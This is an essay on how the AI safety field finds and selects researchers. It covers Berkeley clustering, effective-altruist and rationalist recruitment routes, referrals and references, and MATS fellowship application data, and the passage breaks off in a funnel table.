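There is a good case for gathering researchers in one place despite these drawbacks. A newcomer working alone gets little feedback on their judgment about which projects to pursue, but someone who sits near experienced researchers can watch them drop a weak project in its first week and ask why. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is very slow for work on the newest models. Kidd argues that training a researcher often requires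 an apprenticeship, in which mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to put into words. He bases this on his experience of running MATS, not on measurements.

Better measurements exist for inventors. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used patent records from 1971 to 2007 to compare top American inventors' yearly patents with the size of their local cluster, meaning the number of other inventors in the same city and field. The elasticity was about 0.07, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large produced about 5% more patents a year, and one in a cluster ten times as large produced about 17% more. Lasting differences in talent between people in large and small clusters don't explain this result, because Moretti compared inventors with themselves at other times. Output rose after inventors moved and showed no sign of rising beforehand.

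Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where the collapse of the film manufacturer Kodak roughly halved the local cluster. Rochester inventors at other companies, outside photography, became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors in other cities. They hadn't moved, so the drop isn't explained by better inventors choosing better places. But an elasticity of 0.07 predicts a fall of only about 5% when a cluster halves. Either Rochester's inventors depended unusually heavily on their neighbours, or the city's decline also hurt them in other ways.

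Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%. If AI safety research works in a similar way, spreading researchers out to make the field fairer would reduce how much research it produces.

The study is good evidence that clusters do more than attract able people, but weaker evidence on whether they also get people noticed. A patent examiner doesn't need to have met the inventor, so being well known can't earn a patent directly. It could still help indirectly, if well-known inventors find better collaborators and then produce more. Moretti's inventors also had long lists of patents. A beginner might gain more than they did from being near experts, or might get too little of the experts' time to gain anything.

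In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of meeting people by randomly assigning medical researchers at Harvard to 90-minute sessions where they shared ideas before a grant competition. Two researchers who had been in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, though any given pair was still unlikely to do so. Because the assignment was random, the researchers who met weren't better matched or more able than those who didn't. They already worked for the same institution in the same city, so they started much closer together than Marek and a mentor in Berkeley, yet 90 minutes in one room still changed whom they chose to work with.

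AI safety has no study of either kind. Some of the concentration of talent in Berkeley certainly comes from sorting, because fellowships accept a few per cent of applicants and then bring them there. People who moved, failed to find a mentor and went home are no longer visible, which makes moving look more effective than it is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* credits the Astra fellowship with bringing its writer to the Bay Area, building their connections, finding them an excellent mentor and giving them six months to develop full-time. These benefits came together, so even the writer can't easily tell which mattered.

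Comparing remote fellows with those in Berkeley wouldn't show whether working there improves their research or just gets them noticed, because mentors have had a large say in who may work remotely. A programme could learn more by assigning its Berkeley desks by lottery among accepted fellows willing to work in either place. A year later, judges who didn't know where each fellow had worked could rate their new research proposals. If the Berkeley group's proposals were better, the fellows had probably learned something from working there. If the proposals were equally good but the Berkeley group had more job offers, that would probably be because more employers had met them.

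## How effective-altruist and rationalist ties bring people into view

Marek can't work with a mentor in person while he lives in Wrocław, but he can read LessWrong, join a reading group and book a careers call. The effective altruism and rationalist communities have drawn people into AI safety this way for years, and some of those recruits now select new ones.

### From a student group to a research job

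Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding work on AI risk more than a decade ago. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, few other philanthropists took the subject seriously then, and the field was so small that most of the money went to talent pipelines and new research centres. One early grant of $250,000 went to the programme that became MATS.

Coefficient Giving has an 11-person team for capacity-building work, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of that team, lists MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and university groups among the projects it has funded. A student can therefore hear about AI risk in a reading group, get careers advice, train on a fellowship and work in a shared office, all with support from the same funder. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes much the same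 routes and adds podcasts and videos, where people often first come across the subject.

Adam Kaufman's career shows how these routes connect. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood and has worked there since. Kaufman thinks he probably got the job because of a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub.

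Student groups also push their members to apply. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, recalls that students in the same Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things." Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, applied for a summer fellowship because someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told them to.

Some of these recruits now select others. At 14, Neel Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Yudkowsky, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group, and a call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew. He now leads a MATS stream. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, read the same story at school and helped organise an effective altruism group in Queensland during his physics doctorate.

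The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who collected these accounts admits to cherry-picking them. They all come from people who got into the field, and others may have gone to the same retreats without finding a job. But the accounts show that a group can persuade someone to care about AI risk and introduce them to an employer, sometimes in the same weekend.

### What the surveys counted

Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023 and asked each to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career. The table gives some of the answers reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The shares overlap because each person could name four.

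| Influence | Share naming it | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Writing by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 5% | 17 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| The Effective Altruism Forum | 3% | 11 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Sixty per cent of respondents to Coefficient Giving's survey named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. That figure is probably too high for the whole field. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of projects it pays for. Respondents also included people working on other global catastrophes, and early-career people who looked promising but didn't yet have a job in the field.

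The survey is also dated. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so the 2% for MATS is weak evidence of its importance now. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was even narrower. It focused on people the funder thought had probably been influenced recently, and it had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of effective altruists.

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The results can show what researchers on those forums thought, but not how many researchers in the field use the forums.

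None of these figures gives the share of AI safety researchers who first heard of the field through either community, or the share who identify with one. Someone can enter the field because of an 80,000 Hours adviser and never call themselves an effective altruist. The evidence supports the claim that the two communities were a major source of recruits before 2023, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage for today.

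### A study of the field's culture

In a paper for a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, Ahmed and colleagues studied how these communities hold together. The issue's editors treated the ability to shape discussion of the AI industry as a form of power (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others drawn to the same ideas have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Their method was interpretive. They traced the history of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and then analysed four places where the community works:

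- web forums and careers advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- AI safety research papers;
- prize competitions.

Their main claim is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read a forecast on a forum, enter a prize competition about it and post the result. If readers like the post, the student becomes better known and finds it easier to get funding, even if nobody has decided to favour insiders. The next student then reads the post as part of the field's literature.

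The paper by Ahmed and colleagues opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Marius Hobbhahn's route into the field began similarly. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later went through MATS and founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The people studied in the paper would probably recognise the description, whether or not they accepted its criticism.

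It is much harder to tell from the study how strong the loop is. Ahmed and colleagues chose sites that were central to the community, where a shared culture would be easiest to find, and didn't set out to study neighbouring communities in depth. They didn't count how many safety researchers belong to the community or test whether belonging helped anyone get hired. To measure the loop's strength, someone would need to compare the money and attention that members' work attracts with what equally good work by outsiders attracts. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the culture Ahmed and colleagues described with driving much of today's research and policymaking, which is a bigger claim than a study of four sites can establish.

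### How belonging becomes a sign of promise

A selector who meets a community member on paper can infer several things about them, and some of these bear on the work.

Forum writing is the most informative, because a selector can read the applicant's reasoning. LessWrong also filters contributions to some extent. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears. Readers then vote posts up or down, and votes from users with better standing count for more. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer's article on insularity reported that its members must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A well-received post is therefore evidence of careful thought, but also of agreement with what established readers value. A selector who came from the same forum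 may find it hard to tell the two apart.

Employers learn less from a candidate's vocabulary. On an effective altruism forum, a hiring manager wrote that candidates didn't need to know much about AI safety's in-group language, people or events. Another user asked whether they would at least need terms such as "takeoff speed" and "moral patienthood". The manager wanted candidates to understand existential risk and the idea of very fast AI development, but didn't mind whether they knew the term "takeoff speed". The manager also thought someone interested in the job would probably understand the idea of moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally) without knowing the term. The manager thought that groups in the field had done "a bit too much in-group hiring" and was trying to recruit more widely while keeping people focused on the mission.

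Other selectors seem to draw this line less carefully. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study, is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended. One person had been asked to screen for "taste", among other qualities, with no shared definition of it. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same team, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Few of the jobs seem to have been in research. The hiring side's account is more convincing because those interviewees were describing how their own field works.

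Beliefs about risk are another marker. Selectors may want candidates who take catastrophe seriously, and can test agreement directly, for instance by comparing a candidate's ranking of AI risks with a set ranking. But people in these communities misjudge what their peers believe. In AE Studio's 2024 surveys, effective altruists predicted that their community would rate AI risk 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the actual average was 3.84. Alignment researchers expected their colleagues to think human-level AI was less than five years away, but most didn't. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. A newcomer who repeats what the community supposedly believes may be repeating an exaggerated version of its views, and a selector who rewards this may share the misconception.

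Mutual friends are the hardest marker for an outsider to acquire. Transformer observed that almost any AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. It also said that METR had hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Friends and former colleagues can vouch for a candidate, as can people who have shared an office with them.

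Being active in the effective-altruist or rationalist communities can be a real sign of promise and still be a poor filter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are active in these communities, and 30% of them would do excellent work, compared with 15% of the other 800. Members are then twice as likely to do excellent work, so a busy selector who interviews only members will be pleased with the results. But the selector will miss 120 of the 180 excellent applicants without seeing any sign of it.

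### The argument over insularity

Critics think the field has become closed in ways that harm it. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, argued that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard the field with the suspicion one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." People who felt that way would be unlikely to apply to a programme that told them to read LessWrong.

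Some insiders agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 prominent people in the field a standard list of questions. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the biggest complaints about the safety community's own mistakes were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. However, the interviewees the article cites were mostly worried about politics and public trust. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, thought the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. These answers are weak evidence about selection, because a field could campaign badly and still hire well.

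People often defend recruiting through these networks by pointing to the field's history. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) credits rationalists and effective altruists with the first significant efforts to build the field, and judges that they did a pretty good job overall. Recruiting from those communities wasn't favouritism when hardly anyone else was interested. This history explains how the concentration arose, but it is a weaker reason to keep selecting in the same way now that thousands of strangers apply.

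A more direct defence is that the field needs people who keep asking whether their project is still worth doing, because nobody yet knows which efforts to make AI go well will help. The web programme director at 80,000 Hours, who made this argument in a personal capacity, also argued that effective altruism trains that habit and that a community with explicit moral aims helps its members resist money and hype. If this is right, a selector who looks for community ties is partly looking for something that matters on the job. The habit is close to research taste, since both involve dropping a project that no longer looks worthwhile.

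Someone who funds such work replied that effective altruists still outperform others person for person, for example in founding new research agendas. Another commenter believed that the vast majority of people doing top-tier safety work had broadly effective-altruist values, and named about a dozen researchers. A third pointed out that this depends on who decides what is top-tier. If the top tier consists of research institutes that the movement founded, funded and encouraged its members to join, most of the people in it will share the movement's values. This is a good objection, and it means that the prominence of insiders can't prove they make better researchers, though it doesn't show that their work is overrated.

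Defenders also say that the label "insular" lumps together people who disagree, and AE Studio's sample offers some evidence for this. The alignment researchers in it came almost entirely from the two communities' own forums, yet they were least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches and most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Most rejected the idea that safety work and advancing AI are incompatible. They also thought that existing research was not on track to solve the problem. Many active researchers, then, no longer share the theoretical programme or some of the assumptions associated with the field's founders. This doesn't mean they reject the founding worldview, because people can abandon its methods and still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. Nor does disagreement about research prevent members of a community from hiring their friends.

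### Learning each other's language

Experience in shared offices suggests that newcomers don't automatically pick up the necessary ideas quickly, which would give selectors a reason to require that candidates already know them. A self-described rationalist who works in one such office describes two groups of regulars. One group had thought about alignment since before 2022 and knew the funders and the conferences. The other had come recently from long careers in industry or government. In a policy discussion, most people in the room couldn't take seriously the question of who would own property in space, which the rationalists considered a normal topic.

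The same writer said that rationalists have named, explicit concepts that can be taught in a one-hour session, while professionals learn much of what they know by watching institutions work. To address this, a reader from an international organisation suggested having people from different backgrounds predict how a concrete policy proposal would fare inside a real institution.

The writer also suspected that rationalists control access to much of the money for work on catastrophic risk. If so, professionals might use the expected language in applications without meaning it. One candidate in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had already tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about alignment or competence. As more applicants do this, selectors learn less from the language in an application.

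A fellowship could test how much the shared background matters by admitting outsiders who did well on a work test but knew little about AI safety, and giving them a month of reading and discussion before the research began. Judges from outside the community could then compare their research plans with those of insiders who had scored about the same, without knowing which fellows were which. If the plans were equally good, the concepts would be quick to teach and a bad thing to screen for. If the outsiders still chose worse problems, the case for screening for those concepts would be much stronger.

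Motivation needs a different test, because people may hold the right values at an interview and later leave for a better-paid job. A programme could record each fellow's community ties at entry and check three years later who was still working on safety. Fellows with strong ties might stay longer because they care more, or because their friends tell them about vacancies. Asking those who left whether and how they had looked for another safety job would help to separate these explanations.

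### How far growth has loosened the ties

More people now seem to enter without first passing through either community. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. That is one experienced grantmaker's impression, but other evidence suggests the same. Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, far more than two modest communities are likely to have supplied. The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law and healthcare.

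Turnover was already high by 2024, when only about 40% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had been involved for two years or more. The newer researchers had evidently still found LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, or they wouldn't have seen the survey. People can enter the field by a new route and then join the old network. Students who enter through an AI safety group may not think of it as part of effective altruism, even when the same funder pays for it.

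The backgrounds of the people who choose applicants also change more slowly than those of the applicants. Suppose 70% of people who entered the field before 2023 came through the two communities, compared with 30% of those who have entered since, and mentors need four years' experience. In 2026, about 30% of recent entrants would have come through those communities, compared with 70% of mentors. The gap in background between applicants and mentors would be widest just as the field was becoming more open. Real programmes also recruit mentors from universities and AI companies, which would narrow the gap.

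Researchers could repeat the 2023 survey with a better sample, drawing names from staff lists and author lists on safety papers instead of from forums and recruiting organisations. They could ask people how they first heard of the field and whether they identify with either community. They could also ask whether people already knew the person who selected them, since a newcomer with no interest in effective altruism could still have got in through a friend.

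## How referrals and references decide between candidates

A referral brings a person to a selector's attention, and it needs only a name and an email address. A reference changes how the selector judges someone already under consideration. For example, a friend who mentions Lena to a mentor is giving a referral. If the mentor then asks Lena's former colleague how she reacts when an experiment fails, the colleague's answer is a reference.

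Marek could get a referral from an acquaintance who has never read his work, but it would stop helping him once the mentor opened his application. Even an excellent reference wouldn't help him if he failed the first round at a program like ERA, which asks for references only after that round.

### Why a shortage of supervisors makes references matter

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 people from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most led a team or programme, or had founded an organisation. They described a growing supply of junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money to hire more. Employers therefore want people who need little supervision, and they want strong evidence before they make an offer.

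In these conditions, MATS says, the main hiring signal is having worked directly with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. MATS considers this far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. That is plausible for research taste, which a paper often doesn't show, because someone who worked with the candidate for three months would have seen which ideas the candidate dropped and how quickly.

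The study summarises impressions and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 ranked references first. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. The study didn't check whether people hired on a trusted reference did better than others. MATS also benefits from the conclusion, which presents fellowships, where mentors watch candidates for months, as a crucial route to a job. Some larger organisations weren't short of supervisors and had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

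Other sources do suggest that the field wants experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research by BlueDot also found a need for senior researchers who can mentor others. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an unsigned count of public vacancies at eight AI safety organisations, found that 46% of them had explicitly senior titles.

MATS had already studied this subject in early 2024, when its staff held 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the report on those interviews by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, judged the common claim that the field was short of research leaders only "somewhat" accurate. The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill in managing people often mattered more than original ideas.

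The 2024 study also divided researchers by how they work. "Iterators" run many experiments quickly and learn from the results, while "connectors" develop new theories and research directions. Employers mostly wanted iterators, whom they could recognise from a CV and a timed coding test. Connectors were much harder to identify. A few interviewees thought general intelligence or coding tests would be enough, but the most widely accepted method was a series of long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Those experts had little time, and yams and colleagues noted that they tended to work in communities with restricted access.

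In late 2025 employers still wanted iterators. But most of the technical organisations in the newer study expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. If they are right, demand is moving towards researchers whom selectors can identify only through long acquaintance. References would then matter more even if the supply of mentors improved. The two studies can't establish a trend by themselves, because they interviewed different people and neither counted the answers.

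### Recruiting among people the staff already know

Employers rely on personal connections for non-research roles too. In 2026 two professionals who were trying to enter the field studied how it hires generalists, meaning people who run operations, manage programmes or build organisations. They contacted about 20 organisations and based their first findings on seven interviews and one written reply. Four informants said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Some had tried open hiring rounds, which brought either few applications or candidates who didn't know the field well enough. Organisations also filled posts from within, for example by recruiting research managers from past fellowship cohorts.

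The sample was small and mostly covered field-building and governance groups. The interviewers had also struggled to find such jobs themselves, which they acknowledged as a source of bias. But they included evidence against their own complaint, from a small research organisation that had filled its last operations vacancy through a referral and no longer considered hiring a major problem. Referrals can work very well for the employers that use them while leaving outsiders with no reliable way in.

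Some informants gave another reason for relying on people they know, which is that a phone call to a former colleague is harder to fake than a written application. Language models have made applications so easy to write that a large number of them no longer indicates real interest, and a well-written answer no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly.

In a guide written for its team and later published, the AI safety organisation SaferAI recommends recruiting through contacts, arguing that the best candidates probably won't answer an advert. It tells staff to go through their own networks and to ask MATS, Constellation and similar programmes for shortlists. It also recommends asking each good candidate to name others, then asking those people the same question. The guide covers only how to find candidates and leaves assessing them to a later stage.

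A chain of referrals can reach people an advert would miss, including good researchers who aren't looking for a job. But it starts with the employees' acquaintances. If those acquaintances are all in London and Paris, the chain will reach Marek in Wrocław only if someone in it knows him.

For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), two people at 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of AI safety organisations, who strongly recommended publishing work because employers need to see that a candidate can do it. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people. A published project gives selectors some of the evidence that a reference would, even if the candidate has no referee, but selectors still have to come across it.

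### Why an employee's contacts are worth asking about

Economists have a good explanation for hiring through staff referrals that doesn't depend on favouritism. James Montgomery's 1991 model assumes that able workers tend to know other able workers. An employer can't see how able a stranger is, but it has watched its own employees work, so it can infer something about their friends before meeting them.

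Casella and Hanaki (2005), in *Information channels in labor markets*, describe a simplified model of hiring. Half of all workers are productive and half aren't. Each newcomer knows one older worker, who is more likely than not to be of the same type. A firm that wants to hire by referral asks its employee to pass an offer on to a newcomer they know.

In the calculation below, newcomers have a 70% chance of knowing someone of their own type, and only firms with a productive employee hire by referral.

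1. Some older workers know several newcomers and some know none. A newcomer who knows an employee at one of these firms therefore gets the offer with a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.
2. Among productive newcomers, 70% know such an employee, so about 44% get a job by referral. Among unproductive newcomers it is 30% of 63%, or about 19%.
3. Of the people hired by referral, 70% are productive, compared with 50% of all newcomers. The referral has told the firm something true.
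4. The remaining newcomers look for work on the open market, where only 41% are now productive.

In this example, 56% of the productive newcomers don't get a referral. They are as good as those who do and differ only in whom they know. They also look worse than before, because employers know that the average open applicant is now weaker. Something similar may happen in AI safety if organisations place well-connected candidates before they advertise. A manager who finds the open applicants disappointing would then partly be seeing the effect of earlier referrals.

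Nordström Skans and Hensvik (2013), in *Social networks, employee selection and labor market outcomes*, tested the model with records that link workers to their employers. They identified each employee's network from past coworkers and measured ability with cognitive and non-cognitive test scores that predated the hiring. Their results supported Montgomery's account. In UGA's *Referral networks in labor market may help perpetuate inequality*, the economist Ian Schmutte says that referred workers also almost always stay longer in their jobs. Schmutte takes this as a sign that referrals can improve the match between worker and firm. It could also mean that people are slower to leave a workplace where they have friends.

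Referrals can also pass on an existing imbalance between groups. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020) shows that when one group starts with more than its share of jobs, its members get more referrals and better wages, and the advantage continues into later periods. The economy also produces less, because firms overlook able people in the other group. A preference for one's own group isn't enough to cause this. If both groups hold jobs and receive referrals in proportion to their size, they get equal results however strongly people favour their own.

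Suppose there are equal numbers of good candidates inside and outside the AI safety community, and 100 mentors each refer one person, choosing from their own group 80% of the time. If 70 of the mentors are insiders, insiders receive 62 referrals and outsiders 38. If the mentors are evenly split, each group receives 50. If the people referred become the next mentors, an initial insider share of 70% falls to 62% and then to 57%. But if mentors choose from their own group 95% of the time, it falls only to 68% and then to 66%.

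Casella and Hanaki added an exam to the model that productive workers are more likely to pass, which gives people without contacts another way to show their ability. Firms still hired by referral in most of the cases they examined, even though the exam usually gave more precise information. Unless the exam is extremely precise, it has to be expensive, or weak candidates will take it too and passing will mean little. But if it is expensive, firms can hire a referred worker for less than they would have to pay someone who had taken it. Fellowships don't set wages in this way, so the result applies to them only loosely. Still, an applicant without contacts may spend 30 unpaid hours on work tests to provide evidence that a mentor could get about Lena in one phone call.

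### Whether people recommend the best person they know

In Montgomery's model, the employee doesn't care who gets the offer, but real employees have friends who need jobs. *Who Gets the Job Referral* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) describes an experiment in Kolkata on what people do when asked to recommend someone.

Beaman and Magruder recruited 561 men from randomly chosen households and paid each 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income, to fill in a survey and solve four logic puzzles. Each man could then earn a further fee by bringing back a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. This fee was varied at random. Some men were offered a fixed 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on how well the friend or relative did.

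Just before the friend started, the researchers announced that they would pay the bonus in full whatever happened, so the two men had no reason to make a deal in which the friend tried harder for a share of the money. Any difference between the groups would then come from whom the men had chosen, not from how hard the friends worked.

About 72% of the men came back with someone. Offering a large bonus made them about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a co-worker, up from roughly 13%, and 7 points less likely to bring a relative, down from about 15%, though the evidence for the drop in relatives is weaker. So without a bonus, some men helped their families when they could have found someone more suitable.

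The bonus improved the friends' scores only when the man making the referral was good at the puzzles himself, and it didn't improve them on average. With a large bonus, men who had scored one standard deviation higher brought friends who scored about 0.37 standard deviations higher, on top of the weak relationship seen under fixed fees. Age, education, occupation and the friends' own results on two cognitive tests didn't explain the difference. The men who were good at the puzzles apparently knew something about their friends that an employer couldn't have learned from a CV.

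Beaman and Magruder also asked the men how many of the four puzzles their friend would solve. The average guess was 3.5. Among men who had themselves scored above average, friends predicted to get a perfect score did about 0.8 standard deviations better than friends predicted to solve none. The guesses of men who had scored below average had almost no relation to how their friends did.

A simple rule in the paper explains why both knowledge and incentives matter. Suppose someone can refer either an able friend or a less able one whom they would rather help. They should choose the able friend only if

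bonus > personal gain from helping the other friend ÷ (2 × accuracy − 1)

where accuracy is the chance of being right about whether a friend is able. If the personal gain is worth 20 rupees and accuracy is 0.9, a bonus above 25 rupees is enough. At an accuracy of 0.6 the bonus has to exceed 100 rupees. Someone who is only guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, and no bonus would change their choice.

Solving puzzles in Kolkata is very different from alignment research, and these were one-off jobs in which nobody's reputation was at stake. In AI safety, reputation gives people a reason to recommend carefully, as the bonus did in Kolkata. A mentor in Berkeley who recommends people to the same few employers every year will lose credibility if the recommendations turn out badly. Marek's professor, who may write to Berkeley once in a career, has much less to lose. Employers therefore have a sound reason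 to trust the mentor's praise more, even if the professor knows Marek better than the mentor knows Lena.

But the mentor may also have more to gain from helping a friend. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes* (2021) separates referrals by family and friends from referrals by business contacts, because different people use the two kinds and their effects differ. In the Bay Area's AI safety offices, where colleagues are often close friends or partners, the same person can be both a friend and a business contact.

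### What makes a reference informative

MATS's interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The men in Kolkata also tended to expect their friends to do well. Praise is useful only when the referee would have said something different about a weaker candidate.

Suppose 20% of candidates are excellent. If a professor praises every excellent candidate and 90% of the rest, that praise raises the chance that a candidate is excellent from 20% to about 22%. The same words from a referee who praises 80% of the excellent candidates and only 10% of the others would raise it to about 67%.

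A good reference depends most on the referee having worked directly with the candidate. A referee who has only met Marek at three conferences mostly knows whether he is pleasant and well informed. Even a close collaboration may be too short to judge a candidate. Some employers in the MATS study said that three-month fellowship projects often didn't show whether a researcher was truly independent or had just done well under close supervision.

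A referee's record of accurate judgments also matters, but employers can learn it only from the people they hire. If a mentor recommended ten fellows and an organisation in Berkeley hired four, it knows how those four turned out and usually very little about the other six. It has no record for a professor in Wrocław, who may judge people just as well as the mentor but whose judgment it has had no reason to check. When an employer calls a referee "calibrated", meaning that their praise matches how good people turn out to be, the employer may have checked this against several past hires, or may just know the referee and agree with them about research.

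Comparisons make a reference more precise. "Better at designing controls than anyone else I supervised last year" rules out more than "excellent". A comparison with a past fellow is even more useful if the employer knows that fellow's work. Marek's professor could compare him with five former students by name, but a reader in Berkeley wouldn't know how good they were. The professor could solve this by describing what each of them went on to do.

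What referrers are asked also matters. SaferAI's guide suggests asking people who, among those they have worked with, is best at a particular skill, rather than who is the best researcher they know in a field. One such skill is finding the most important questions and building a research agenda around them. The narrower question is harder to answer with the name of a generally impressive friend. MATS's interviewees wanted a similar evaluation in writing, with mentors rating each departing fellow on a standard form for research taste, speed, communication and independence. But if mentors gave nearly everyone top marks, the form would soon be no more useful than the professor's letter.

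When a referee is well known but barely knows the candidate's work, the reference mainly shows who the candidate has had access to. Lena might get two warm sentences from a famous researcher who once shared an office with her. The employer learns that she has spent time around capable people and that one of them likes her. By Montgomery's reasoning, even this has some value, but much less than the researcher's name suggests.

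### How one place leads to the next

The shortage of supervisors in AI safety makes employers want trusted references, but it also limits who can get one. A reference from a known researcher usually requires a few months of that researcher's supervision, so most people have to compete for a supervised place without the kind of reference that would help them win it.

Suppose Lena and Marek are equally good and each applies for one place a year. An applicant has a 30% chance of getting a place with a reference from someone the selectors trust, and a 10% chance without one. Anyone who gets a place leaves with such a reference, but only Lena starts with one. After three years, Lena has a 66% chance of having won at least one place, compared with 27% for Marek. On average, she will have won 0.9 places and he about 0.36.

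By then Lena may really be the better researcher, since each place also gave her training and feedback. Anyone who checked would find that her references had predicted good work, but she was able to do some of that work only because the references had got her a place.

Programmes also share information about candidates, which strengthens the loop. Astra and MATS use the same references for people who apply to both. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some programmes turn down promising applicants but recommend them to other programmes. This helps good candidates who were unlucky the first time, if they came close enough for somebody to remember them.

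When several programmes rely on the same referee, employers can easily count one opinion more than once. If an enthusiastic referee helps Lena get two fellowships, a hiring manager who sees both on her CV may count three favourable judgments, though much of that evidence could come from the one person who supervised her first project. Similarly, if both programmes rejected Marek because neither recognised his referee, the two rejections reflect the same missing information. To find out how much of the support for Lena is independent, the manager could ask her later mentors what they had seen for themselves and whose opinion they had read before they chose her.

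## What one large fellowship's application data show

Application records can show how often an advantage made a difference, which interviews and personal accounts of how selectors choose can't. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated 10 May 2026, uses records from five MATS cohorts, from summer 2024 to summer 2026. Its 31 short reports compare what applicants put on their forms with whether mentors wanted them and, for some cohorts, with how mentors later rated them.

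### Where the figures come from

The analysis is unsigned and is published on a pages.dev address, which anyone can set up through the hosting company Cloudflare, rather than on MATS's own site. Its stated purpose is to help design the selection process for autumn 2026. It uses anonymised applications, mentors' ratings and an alumni survey, which would be hard to get without access to MATS's records. Notes left in the text, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that the author used an AI assistant to run the analyses and write them up.

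MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the figures or published later ones. Its own pages give the same cohort size as the analysis, and the 5.7% offer rate falls within the 4 to 7% that MATS tells applicants to expect. MATS also describes a centralised review in its autumn 2026 process, as the analysis does for summer. The start date fits less well, because the analysis describes the summer programme as having just started, while MATS gives June as its first month. The figures are probably genuine, but outsiders can't check them.

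The text and the tables disagree in several places. The tables are more reliable because the text only interprets them, but they are also inconsistent. One report counts 804 applicants at the stage where streams review applications, while *10.0 process & design questions* gives 1,064. The count for the largest track is 638 in one place and 791 in another. The author also made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few will look striking by chance.

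### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The table follows the summer 2026 applicants, using the counts in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the opening screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
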